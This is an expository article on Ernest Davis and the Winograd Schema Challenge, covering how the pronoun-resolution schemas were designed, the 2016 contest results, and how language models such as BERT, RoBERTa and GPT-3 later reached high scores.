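# Ernest Davis and the Winograd Schema Challenge

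## What a Winograd schema is and what the 2012 paper claimed for it

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a computer program understands ordinary English. The program reads a short text with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "it" or "they", and picks which of two people or things the pronoun refers to. People do this without effort. The test's designers believed that a program could do as well as people only if it had commonsense knowledge, which is what nearly everyone knows about objects, space, time and other people's motives but rarely states.

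Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the test in 2010 and wrote the first sentences for it. Ernest Davis, who has taught computer science at New York University since 1983 and studies how to automate commonsense reasoning, then wrote most of the published collection. Leora Morgenstern, a researcher at the contractor SAIC, joined them to expand Levesque's argument into *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), which she presented at a conference.

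### One word, two answers

Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who published this sentence in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators, although the grammar stays the same. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a retrospective that reached a journal in 2023, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) spell out the knowledge that a reader presumably uses and that the sentence doesn't state. A council that expects violence from a group has a reason to refuse it a permit, while the group's own fear of violence would rarely give the council one. With "advocated", the council has a reason to refuse if the demonstrators advocate violence, but rarely if the council itself does.

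Winograd's original point was about translation. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, notes that the 1970 thesis version of the sentence had "women" where the 1972 version has "demonstrators". In French, "they" would be *ils* for the councilmen and *elles* for the women, so a translator has to work out who "they" refers to before choosing the pronoun. The 1972 wording made the sentence clearer but removed this difference between the French pronouns.

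A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences, like these, that differ in one or two words. That difference changes the referent, the person or thing the pronoun stands for. Each sentence is called a schema half, and the word that changes is called the special word.

Levesque's own example has become the standard one: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Both "the trophy" and "the brown suitcase" are singular and inanimate, so grammar doesn't determine which one "it" refers to. The special word is "big" in this half of the schema and "small" in the other, and changing it switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A reader has to know that a thing can fail to fit because it is too large or because its container is too small, and then work out which the sentence describes. Davis (2011), in *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning in Interpreting Text and Narrative*,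 found that even short, simple texts often raise spatial problems of "surprising logical complexity".

To make a test question, the organisers pick one half of a schema at random, add "What is too big?" (or "too small?") and offer two answers, the trophy and the suitcase. They do the same for every schema in a hidden collection. A machine can mark the answers, and a person who reads the sentences should get nearly all of them right. Levesque and colleagues thought that 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing, and that a person would need about 25 minutes. They were right about guessing: a guesser averages 25 correct answers with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a score of 45 is more than five standard deviations above chance.

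### What the twin sentence rules out

Some simple rules for resolving pronouns require no understanding of the text. One is to choose the nearest noun, and another is to choose the subject of the preceding sentence, which in ordinary text is the referent more often than the object is. A program with a few such rules can look quite competent at resolving the pronouns on a page of a novel.

A Winograd schema pairs two nearly identical sentences so that a program can't get both right by always choosing the subject. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2016), give the example of a customer who walks into a bank and stabs a teller. The next sentence is either "He was immediately taken to the emergency room" or "He was immediately taken to the police station." A program that always chooses the subject answers "the customer" both times,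 which is correct only for the police station.

The same argument applies to any program that ignores the special word and chooses by other features, such as word order, sentence length or which noun is nearer. These features are identical in the two halves of a schema, so the program gives the same answer to both. Because the correct answers are opposite, it gets exactly one half of each schema right and scores 50% when tested on both halves. In a real test, with one half drawn at random from each pair, its score will vary, but the expected score is still 50%.

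That proof rules out every clue that leaves out the special word, but it doesn't cover clues that use the word, some of which also have very little to do with understanding.

### The three conditions

Levesque and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a proper schema. It must be easy for a human reader, it must not be solvable using selectional restrictions, and it must be what they called Google-proof.

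Selectional restrictions are limits on which nouns a word can sensibly apply to. The paper's example of a failure is "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative. Changing that one word flips the answer, as it should in a pair of twins, but pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so a program can answer by matching the adjective to the noun and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Morgenstern and colleagues conceded that knowing this about pills is also a kind of common sense, but they thought it a shallower kind because it takes only one fact, while the bank example needs several in combination (stabbings cause injuries, hospitals treat injuries, police arrest attackers).

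"The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" fails for a subtler reason. The other half of the schema replaces "fast" with "slow". Either vehicle could be going fast, so no selectional restriction applies. But "racecar" and "fast" appear together in text, so counting words would push a program towards the right answer. The 2012 paper fixes this by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. Using people's names also avoids the problem, since nothing in a body of text ties Joan rather than Susan to giving help.

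A schema is Google-proof if no obvious statistical test over a large body of text will reliably pick the referent. Where Davis and his co-authors had doubts about a schema, they compared the number of pages Google returned for the competing phrases, and advised readers to take these experiments with "several grains of salt". In one schema, word association suggests the wrong answer. Somebody stirs coffee with a pen, and "it" gets full of either ink or coffee. Ink is associated with pens, but it is the coffee that gets full of ink. The authors recognized that if the designers had thrown out every schema where association gives the right answer, a contestant could simply choose the answer that association disfavors. They judged this strategy too risky to be worth much.

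The requirement that people find the answer obvious is harder to meet than it sounds. Levesque and colleagues wanted sentences that "your Aunt Edna" could answer at once, ideally without noticing any ambiguity. The wrong reading need not be impossible. In some bizarre town the councillors might advocate violence and refuse the permit to make their point, but Aunt Edna will not think of that. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", Bill is clearly the winner. The writer then needs a word to replace "jealous" that makes Frank the winner, and "pleased" doesn't work because Frank might be pleased for Bill. They eventually made Bill a "longtime rival" and had Frank feel either "vindicated" or "crushed", but then worried that the vocabulary had become too rich.

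How much the Google-proof condition excluded depends on what counts as "obvious." The failures in the paper all involve a link between one word and another, and when Davis restated the condition in 2016, he gave "single word associations" as his example of the statistics to guard against. That leaves open a program that has taken in enough text to judge how likely the entire sentence is with each noun in the pronoun's place. Such a program uses the special word, so the 50% proof does not apply to it. The 2012 paper called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could flip the answer in Winograd's example. This was a prediction about what can be extracted from text and did not follow from the design of the schemas. Language models had proved it wrong by 2019.

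### The quarrel with the Turing test

In the paper, Levesque and colleagues proposed the schemas as a replacement for the Turing test. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that instead of arguing about whether machines can think, people should ask whether a machine could hold a typed conversation so well that an interrogator could not tell it from a person. Levesque and colleagues agreed that behaviour is what counts and that typed English is a rich enough medium to display it, but they objected to using a conversation as the test.

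First, the Turing test rewards deception. Asked "How tall are you?", a machine has to invent a body or dodge the question, and Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern thought it should be able to show that it is thinking without pretending to be somebody. Second, free conversation makes dodging easy. ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, persuaded some people that they were talking to a psychotherapist, partly because we expect a therapist to say little beyond "go on". In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing test, the judges had five minutes, and the successful programs filled the time with jokes, wordplay and canned small talk. In 2014, after the paper appeared, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced ten of thirty judges, after five minutes each, that it was human, and Morgenstern and colleagues attributed this to its skill at shallow talk.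 Third, the grading is open to dispute, since two interrogators can read the same transcript and reach different verdicts.

These complaints apply most strongly to short, undemanding versions of the test. Turing had imagined an interrogator questioning the machine closely about sonnets, which demands more than five minutes of banter. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" admits that its own questions demand less than Turing's, but it offers a test that is harder to abuse.

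Levesque and colleagues had considered other replacements for the Turing test, including the captcha, the distorted string of digits that websites ask visitors to type in. People find captchas easy, programs at the time found them hard, and marking them takes no judgement. They rejected captchas because a classifier trained on an enormous database of distorted digits could conceivably do as well as people, and its success wouldn't justify any general conclusion. This is a good objection, but it also applies to resolving pronouns, more than they seem to have noticed. They would presumably have replied that a schema can be about anything.

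Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern took a more favourable view of recognizing textual entailment, a family of tests in which a program reads a passage and decides whether a second statement follows from it. For example, if the police have recovered Edvard Munch's painting "The Scream", does it follow that Munch painted "The Scream"? A program cannot evade a yes-or-no question with chatter. But the organisers of these tests told people to answer yes if a typical reader would infer that the statement was most likely true. By that standard, it follows that the recovered painting was worth more than $1,000, although the passage does not strictly entail this. Levesque and his co-authors did not want a practical test to depend on such a delicate point of logic. They also found the actual questions too easy, citing one that asked whether at least 30 people had died in an attack that killed at least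 35. A Winograd schema also offers two possible answers, but it does not rely on the notion of entailment, because the program only has to decide whom a pronoun such as "they" refers to.

### What a pass would mean

Levesque and colleagues gave a strong and a weak version of their claim. The strong version is that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They did not defend this version, because doing so would have meant settling the philosophical question that Turing had carefully avoided. The weak version is that a machine that passes is very probably "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". They also replied to the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument holds that a system could produce all the right answers without understanding anything. They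 thought it highly unlikely that such a system could fit inside the universe.

The weak claim is very hard to refute. People are thinking when they work out who feared violence, so a machine that gives the same answers is behaving as thinking people do. Because this holds whatever goes on inside the machine, a researcher learns rather little from it. The paper relies mostly on a different claim, that a program must contain commonsense knowledge to pass, including knowledge of space, time, physical objects, emotions and social life. This is an empirical claim about every possible program, and the main support for it was a sense of how people do the task. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, later called the assumption a mistake.

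In the 2012 paper, Levesque and colleagues called the knowledge-based approach "the most likely path to success", though they granted that it still faced "tremendous scientific hurdles". In this approach, which John McCarthy had described in 1959, researchers write down facts in a formal language and give the program procedures for reasoning with them. Levesque and colleagues hoped that the challenge would encourage more such work. They recognised that statistical methods had brought real gains in summarising texts and answering questions, but considered these tasks limited and did not expect the gains to carry over.

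"The Winograd Schema Challenge" takes two positions on whether a statistical solution would count. It first says that if statistics over large bodies of text work better, "so be it", and calls the challenge "agnostic" on the matter. A few paragraphs later, it says that systems using statistics alone, without world knowledge or any method that simulates reasoning, are not "conforming to the spirit of the test".

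The two passages seem hard to reconcile. The first explicitly allows programs that use statistics "to learn patterns of pronoun referents", which sounds very much like what the second rules out. This makes it difficult to read them together as allowing a program to gather knowledge by any method, as long as it then reasons with that knowledge. The organisers also couldn't have used the scores to enforce the spirit of the test, because a score shows only which answers were right, not how the program reached them.

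Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern probably did not expect to need any enforcement. They preferred invented sentences to natural ones because they thought a careful writer could rule out knowledge-free methods in advance. If every schema really was Google-proof, a program running on statistics alone would fail, and the two passages would never conflict. That put the burden on whoever wrote the sentences, mostly Davis.

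## How Davis wrote the schemas and how the 2016 contest used them

Levesque's first paper on the challenge included eighteen schemas he had written. Davis wrote another 89 in 2010, most of them in about a month that summer. He worked an hour a day and, according to Kocijan and colleagues, reliably wrote three schemas in that time, "rarely fewer, almost never more". The linguist Ray Jackendoff suggested four schemas.

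Davis put the schemas online and invited readers to send in others. An early version of his web page, *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* (2011), lists 114. David Bender, who also tested how well people do on the schemas, later wrote roughly twenty others, and Davis took a few from published papers. The page grew to 150 schemas. A stricter machine-readable version, which researchers call WSC285, consists of 285 single sentences. Some researchers report scores on only the first 273, a set they call WSC273.

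Davis went on correcting the page. The early version reversed the answers to one schema, so that the sponsors of a bill were in the majority in a room full of their opponents. Another schema originally had Medvedev ceding the presidency to Putin because he was more (or less) popular. The later version of *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* calls the two men Kirilov and Shatov, so that a program can't look up which politician is more popular. Davis kept one schema that people can answer without reading the sentence, because it asks whether "Tina" or "Terpsichore" is easier to pronounce. He called this an anomaly but did not consider it a defect.

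In the autumn of 2015 he wrote 60 more for the coming contest, somewhat more slowly, and never published them.

### Why three an hour was the limit

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern expected schemas to be easy to write. They even thought that a writer with a restricted vocabulary could produce large numbers of them and target chosen areas of common sense. Davis kept a list of failed attempts that shows why this didn't happen.

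Many of Davis's failed schemas are good sentences with no usable twin. *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas* includes this one: "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish." "Them" refers to the mistakes, and changing "foolish" to "worthless" makes it refer to the books. But "foolish mistakes" is such a common phrase that a program could get the answer by counting how often the words appear together. In another attempt, scientists study three species of deep-water fish, and "they" were not known until recently. Davis could not find a replacement for "known" that would make "they" refer to the scientists but could also sensibly describe fish.

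Davis kept a schema about a flower pot in the collection for a while. It paired "I brought the flower pot out to the garage. It is full of dirt" with the twin "It is full of tools". He removed it after several readers found the version with tools confusing. A garage full of tools is not much more plausible than a flower pot full of tools.

Davis also tried a text in which somebody puts a chair in a doorway to keep the dogs out of the kitchen, but it is too wide, or too small. The doorway is too wide and the chair is too small. People call doorways wide more often than they call chairs wide, so a program can rely on that preference to find the answer. If the writer uses "too narrow" instead, the chair must be what is too narrow, but "narrow" suits a doorway better, and the reader stumbles. Readers use the same associations as programs do, which makes schemas hard to write. If the association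 agrees with the sense, a program can solve the schema by association alone, and if it disagrees, people may no longer find the sentence easy.

Grammar also causes problems. *Pragmatic constraints and pronoun reference disambiguation* (Davis 2022) collects texts in which only one referent makes sense but English doesn't allow it, such as "Ann has two sons. Barbara has no children. Her children are in elementary school." Only Ann has children, but readers take "her" to mean Barbara's, which contradicts the previous sentence. The text reads normally if it mentions Barbara before Ann. Davis thinks the original order fails even when Fred replaces Barbara, although "her" could then only mean Ann's.

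A small connecting word can determine whether a pronoun can be read as intended. In one example, Robert wakes at nine, "while" Samuel wakes at six, "so he had more time to get ready for school". Samuel must be the one with more time, yet Davis finds it impossible to read "he" as Samuel. If "but" replaces "while", he finds the reading fine. He suggests that a pronoun's referent has to be in the focus of the narrative, but admits that this explains very little until somebody can say what puts a person in focus.

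These judgements of English are Davis's own, and he notes that he did not check them on other people. The linguist Andrew Kehler did test some similar sentences, including "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence." This describes the same refusal as Winograd's sentence, but Kehler's readers generally took "they" to be the demonstrators. So a schema needs a sentence whose form lets the pronoun refer to either candidate, and two alternative words that each make a different candidate fit the meaning without changing that form.

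Davis once misread such a pronoun himself. He read in an article that the novelist Jim Powell had found letters from George Meredith, a Victorian novelist, "to his great-great-grandmother", and took "his" to mean Meredith's. It meant Powell's, since hardly anyone could write to his own great-great-grandmother. The sentence would have made a schema with "friend" as the other special word, but Davis dropped it because it was too easy to misread.

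### Whether 273 sentences are enough

At this rate the collection stayed small. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) argued that a score above 50% on 273 sentences could be luck. A program that guesses needs 151 correct answers to beat 55%, and has roughly a 4.5% chance of getting at least that many. If ten programs guess and somebody reports only the best score, the chance that it beats 55% is 1 − 0.955^10, or about 37%.

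Kocijan, Davis and their co-authors replied that nobody needed such fine distinctions. A sample of 100 voters is too small for an election poll, which needs to be accurate to within two or three points. But they estimated that people scored around 95% on the schemas and the programs of 2011 little better than 50%, and 100 questions are enough to separate these easily. They wrote that if a program gets 50 out of 100, one can reject with a confidence of around 1 − 10^−36 the hypothesis that its true accuracy is 95%.

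The binomial distribution gives the exact figure. The probability that a program with 95% accuracy gets 50 or fewer right is the sum, for k from 0 to 50, of

C(100, k) × 0.95^k × 0.05^(100 − k).

This comes to about 7 × 10^−38, nearly all of it from the term for exactly 50 correct answers. The published figure is therefore about 14 times too large, but this doesn't affect the argument.

Both groups calculated correctly, but they addressed different questions. Trichelair and colleagues showed that a score of 55% means very little, especially if it is the best of several attempts. Kocijan and colleagues showed that the test can distinguish a program at human level from one that guesses. In 2018 most programs scored somewhere in between, where luck quickly becomes a poor explanation as scores rise. One system that Trichelair and colleagues examined got 174 of the 273 right, or 64%, and guessing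 would produce a score that high about four times in a million. The collection can't rank two programs a few points apart, since the standard error of a score near 60% is about three points.

Trichelair and colleagues also objected that the collection had no separate sentences for training and tuning a program. Davis and his co-authors saw no point in training a program on schemas, because they wanted to test programs that claimed to resolve pronouns in general. The collection is large enough to measure performance on schemas, but they conceded that a hundred or so schemas would leave most areas of common sense untested.

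### A first round without schemas

In July 2014 Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, agreed to sponsor a competition with a $25,000 prize. The organisers expected to hold it every year or two. Morgenstern and colleagues thought writing new schemas each time would be too burdensome, so they added a qualifying round of pronoun disambiguation problems (PDPs). These are pronoun questions that the organisers take or adapt from real text, and they have no twin sentences. Only programs that scored at least 90% on the PDPs would be tested on schemas.

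One PDP comes from a picture book: "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." The final "it" refers to the wart, rather than the donkey or the leg. Unlike a schema, a PDP can have more than two possible answers.

The organisers chose PDPs to save labour, but found that they had other advantages. Such pronouns are common in ordinary writing, so a program that can handle them is useful. Novelists also write about subjects that a few computer scientists might not think of. Kocijan and colleagues cite a passage in which Mama sits down beside Sarah, strokes her hair and lets her weep. Working out who is stroking whose hair takes some knowledge of how parents comfort children, which no schema in the collection covers. It would also be hard to find a small change to the text that made Sarah do the stroking.

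Collecting PDPs was easier than writing schemas, but it still took work. For *A Corpus of Challenging Pronoun Disambiguation Problems, Adapted from Children’s Books*, Davis and Pan (2015) used a program to extract 5,000 short sentences from 178 old children's books. They threw out most of them by hand and rewrote many of the rest, partly to remove racist passages and partly because they couldn't stand Horatio Alger's prose. This left 403 problems. Unlike the designers of schemas, they allowed problems that selectional restrictions can solve, since they wanted to check that entrants had mastered the basics first. They removed most texts in which the answer was simply the latest noun in the same grammatical role as the pronoun.

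They had to do this because a PDP has no twin on which such a rule would fail. The organisers can only read each text and judge whether the answer can be worked out from its structure.

### How well people do

The organisers needed a human score to set a pass mark. Bender had given 403 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 40 questions each, and their answers matched the intended ones 92.1% of the time. Isaak and Michael, in *A Data-Driven Metric of Hardness for WSC Sentences*, add that some of these workers did not know some of the concepts in the sentences, and that their scores varied with their familiarity with the concepts. This is plausible because the collection mentions things some people may not know, such as a crop duster and a chess player's bishop.

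Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, then tested the contest's 108 PDPs and 89 unpublished schemas on 21 people. Nearly all were students or graduates of Davis's department, and two thirds were not native speakers of English. They answered on paper and could write "X" if they found a question truly ambiguous. Nobody saw both halves of the same schema. The participants gave the intended answer to 91% of the PDPs, and to 92% and 93% of the two sets of schema halves.

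Nine people answered each half. On three of the 178 halves, most of them rejected the writer's intended answer. Davis and colleagues called these three very badly designed and thought it probably unreasonable to say that the readers were wrong. Only 38 of the 89 schemas got the intended answer from all nine readers on both halves. Carelessness could explain many of the other results, even if the sentences are as obvious as they should be. If readers slipped on 3% of questions at random, about four schemas in ten would have at least one wrong answer.

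The organisers used these results to choose 60 PDPs and 60 schema halves. On the chosen PDPs, 96.75% of the answers had been the intended ones. That figure is biased upward because the organisers had chosen the questions partly based on those same answers, and they said it was not a sound measure. They set the threshold for "near human" performance at 90%, which they called conservative.

A later experiment in German found more disagreement. Petersen and Spalek (2025), in *A German WSC dataset comparing coreference resolution by humans and machines*, translated 25 pairs of sentences from WSC273, left out the pronoun and asked native speakers to fill it in. With ten answers per sentence, the majority was right every time, but individuals were right only 85% of the time. The task was harder than the original because participants chose among three pronouns and "es" could also refer to the whole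 situation. Still, a majority vote can make a sentence look easier than it is. On sentences derived from WinoGrande, which crowd workers wrote, individuals were right 61% of the time.

In all these experiments, people had to resolve the pronoun. The 2012 paper described a stronger ideal, in which an ordinary reader would not even notice the ambiguity. Kocijan and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

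### The contest of July 2016

The contest took place at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in New York. Four teams took part, and one of them entered three programs, according to the organisers' report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, AI Magazine, 2017). Some accounts therefore list four contestants and others six systems.

| Entrant | Approach | Correct out of 60 | With corrected input |
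|---|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu, program 1 | Neural network and a database of everyday facts | 28 | 29 |
| Quan Liu, program 2 | As above, different version | 29 | 35 |
| Quan Liu, program 3 | As above, different version | 27 | 35 |
| Nicos Isaak | Knowledge extracted from the web, probabilistic engine | 29 | – |
| Patrick Dhondt | Hand-written logical axioms | 27 | – |
| Denis Robert | Logical inference | 19 | – |

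The best score is usually given as 58%, or 35 out of 60, but Liu's programs reached it only after the organisers repaired some unexpected punctuation in the input file. On the day, no program got more than 29 right, or 48%. Even the corrected score was far below the 54 needed for the second round, so the organisers did not hold that round. Because the Winograd schemas were reserved for it, the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition ever held included none. The organisers awarded no prizes, since even the smaller ones, of up to $1,000, required more than 65%.

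The score of 58%, or 35 of 60, could have come from guessing. Because some PDPs had three or more possible answers, guessing would have scored about 44% on the 108 problems from which the organisers drew the test. A guesser would therefore get about 26 of 60 right, and a score of 29 would be quite ordinary. One guesser has roughly a 2% chance of reaching 35, but if six programs all guess independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. Trichelair and colleagues later made the same point about the best of ten, and it applies more strongly to 60 questions than to 273. Liu's programs may well have been doing something useful, but the contest could not establish that.

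Kocijan and colleagues say the other scores were low because most of these entrants had given their programs only the specific knowledge that the published examples required. Patrick Dhondt, one of the entrants, gives a different account in *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019). He writes that he had practised on the published schemas and learned of the switch to prose from 1940s children's novels three weeks before the deadline for posting his program. The organisers had explained the plan in AI Magazine, but he says that they put it on the contest website too late and that several would-be entrants backed out. Robert's program, which scored below chance, was not built for questions with more than two answers.

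Some of the errors Dhondt's program made came from missing knowledge. It had no information about onions, so it could not work out why somebody had cut up tulip bulbs and put them in the hamburgers. Most of the errors were more mundane. The program shortened "Edward" to "Ed" and then could not find "Ed" among the answers. It also had trouble with long sentences with interruptions, which schemas don't have. Dhondt concluded that the test mixed grammar and common sense so thoroughly that nobody could tell which had failed.

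Dhondt also thought that following the conventions of prose helped a program answer the questions. By his recount, which added two answers his program had left out, it got 29 right, 21 of them through rules of grammar and continuity. One such rule is that a pronoun in an active role refers to the last noun in an active role. When he switched off everything except continuity, the program again got 29. This shows that his common-sense axioms added nothing to the total, but it is weak evidence that shallow rules could answer the questions, because a guesser could easily have got 29 too. The organisers' vetting seems to have worked reasonably well against the continuity rule.

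According to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that ran the competition, the organisers offered it again at a conference in 2018, but the 2016 contest was the only one held, and Nuance withdrew its sponsorship. Charles Ortiz, an organiser who worked at Nuance, had not expected a winner in 2018. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, he said that a winning program would have demonstrated "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge".

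## How language models came to solve the schemas

The knowledge-based programs that Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern favoured could do well on the schemas if people prepared the input. In 2019 Arpit Sharma published a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of WSC285 when people translated the sentences by hand and supplied the background facts. When a parser translated the sentences, the program solved fewer than 50%, which is no better than guessing. Kocijan and colleagues, who report these figures in their retrospective, found that extracting the information was usually the bottleneck, because even a small error at that stage can make a schema unsolvable.

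An earlier program by Sharma and others got 69% on a selected subset of the schemas but did no better than chance on a different subset. In 2018, Ali Emami and others built the first program to beat guessing on all of WSC273. It turned each sentence into search queries and looked through the results for evidence about each candidate. It got 156 sentences right, or 57.1%. Someone guessing would score that high about once in a hundred tries.

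### Choosing the likelier sentence

The method that eventually worked uses neither a parser nor a list of facts. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, put each candidate in place of the pronoun and asked a language model which of the two sentences was more probable. A language model of this kind gives a probability for each word, given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. For a sentence of n words with the pronoun at position k, the score of a candidate c is

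full score(c) = P(w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c, wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ).

Trinh and Le also tried a variant that scores only the words after the candidate:

partial score(c) = P(wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c).

One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The probabilities below are invented and cover only the words after "because", since the earlier words are the same for both candidates.

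| | the trophy | the suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate, after "because" | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| "is" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "too" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "big" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Partial score (last three multiplied) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Full score (all four multiplied) | 0.00003 | 0.00004 |

The partial score is higher for the trophy, which is correct. The full score is higher for the suitcase, only because this imaginary model gives "the suitcase" a higher probability at that point, before it has reached "big". If we replace "big" with "small" and swap the last two probabilities, so that "small" has 0.1 after the trophy and 0.3 after the suitcase, both scores are higher for the suitcase, which is now correct. Partial scoring therefore gives the correct answer to both halves of the schema, while full scoring gives "the suitcase" both times and is right only once.

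Trinh and Le found that full scoring went wrong mainly at the candidate itself. Leaving the candidate out of the score helped only a little, though. One of their models got 56.4% of WSC273 with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring, a difference of seven sentences. Combining ten models gave 61.5%. They then collected about a million web documents that shared the most phrases with the test questions, trained four more models on these, and reached 63.7%. The documents didn't come with answers, but using the test to choose them makes the last figure a little less impressive. A combination of five models got 70% on the 60 PDPs from the 2016 contest, where the best entrant had scored 58% after corrections.

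They also checked which words decided the models' answers. For each word, they divided its probability given the right candidate by its probability given the wrong one. The special word had one of the two highest ratios in 97 of 133 cases, which they took to indicate "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". The result does show that the models were not relying only on clues such as word order. But the conclusion seems too generous, because a model would produce the same high ratio if "big" had merely appeared often near "trophy" in its training text.

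### What fine-tuning added

GPT-2, a larger language model that OpenAI released in 2019, raised the score to 70.7% with no training on pronoun problems. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) reached a similar score by fine-tuning a smaller model, Google's BERT, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They first blanked out the pronoun and compared the probabilities BERT gave the two candidates, which scored 61.9%. They then fine-tuned BERT on 1,322 easier problems that undergraduates had written, after removing six that reappear in WSC273, and its score rose to 71.4%.

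The training minimised

L = −log P(right) + α × max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + β).

The first term rewards the model for giving the right candidate a high probability, and the second penalises it if the wrong candidate's probability comes too close. Adding 2.4 million problems made automatically from Wikipedia raised the score to 72.5%, though training on those problems alone did not improve BERT's score. Training on twin sentences together also seemed to help. The model scored 70.3% when trained on half the student problems in complete pairs and 66.3% when trained on one sentence from every pair, although the scores differ by only 11 sentences.

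A better model and much more training material raised the score to 90%. For *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues paid crowd workers to write twin sentences, and required each worker to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article to vary the topics. The workers wrote about 77,000 questions, of which other workers approved 53,000. After fine-tuning on the resulting collection, RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, got 90.1% of WSC273 without training on any of its sentences. When fine-tuned on the student problems instead, RoBERTa got 83.1%. The better model therefore accounted for about 12 of the nearly 19 points gained over BERT's 71.4%, and the larger set of problems accounted for the other seven.

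| Date | System | Fine-tuned on | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and web searches | – | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Fourteen language models combined | – | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | – | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Student and Wikipedia problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | – | 88.3% |

GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model, nearly matched RoBERTa without fine-tuning, so the success is hard to attribute to training on schemas alone.

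### WinoGrande as a test

Sakaguchi and colleagues also wanted a harder test than Davis's collection, and tried to remove accidental clues automatically. They used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If at least three quarters of the classifiers' predictions for a question were correct, the question was a candidate for removal. They removed up to 500 questions at a time and repeated this until fewer than 500 qualified. One of the removed questions was about a monkey that loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". A program can solve this by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey loved.

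This left 12,282 questions, on which RoBERTa got 79.1% and people 94%. The released collection has about 44,000 because it includes the discarded questions as extra training material. RoBERTa scored no better than chance when it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but it scored 74.7% when it trained on a random 10,234 from the full set. The small difference in the number of questions can't explain that gap. RoBERTa learned something from the discarded questions that helped it answer those that survived the filter, so the filter must have removed useful information as well as worthless clues.

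Kocijan and colleagues were unimpressed by the sentences themselves. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and word association is enough to tell who had terrible nerves. In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", so the text contains the answer. In a third, duellists choose a knife over a gun because it "could partially injure them". The filter also often removed one twin and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues counted 56% of the filtered questions as having no twin, while Sakaguchi and colleagues had reported a third. A program that ignores the special word is not guaranteed to score 50% on those questions.

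The examples that Sakaguchi and colleagues present as good include the sentence about Robert and Samuel's mornings in which Davis could not read "he" as Samuel. WinoGrande avoids this problem by using a blank instead of a pronoun, since "Samuel had more time" reads well. Strictly speaking, this also means that the questions no longer test pronouns.

The harder test didn't last long. By 2021 a fine-tuned model called UNICORN had reached about 91%.

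### How much flaws in the test explain

Trichelair and colleagues asked annotators to find schemas in WSC273 that word association could solve, and they picked out 37 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. Word association helps here because people repair roofs more often than trees. The early language models clearly benefited from such sentences. Trinh and Le's combined models solved 83.8% of the 37 and 60.6% of the other 236, according to figures that Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues reproduce.

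However, the 37 sentences can't account for a score of 90%. RoBERTa got 246 sentences right, so even if it got all 37, it also got 209 of the other 236, or 89%.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates wherever the sentence still made sense, which should reverse the answer. The fine-tuned BERT was the more accurate program in 2019, but it changed its answer correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for the 2018 system that used web searches.

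In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough case against the high scores, attributing them to lax scoring, leftover clues, and knowledge that the models had picked up from fine-tuning.

Their remedy for lax scoring was to give a point only if a model solved both halves of a schema. A model that gets 90% of the halves right on 100 schemas makes 20 errors. If the errors come two to a schema, it fails ten schemas and its pair score is 90%, but if each error is in a different schema, it fails 20 and its pair score is 80%. Pair scoring can therefore lower the score of anyone who makes mistakes, including people. A person who gets 92% of halves right would score between 84% and 92% on pairs.

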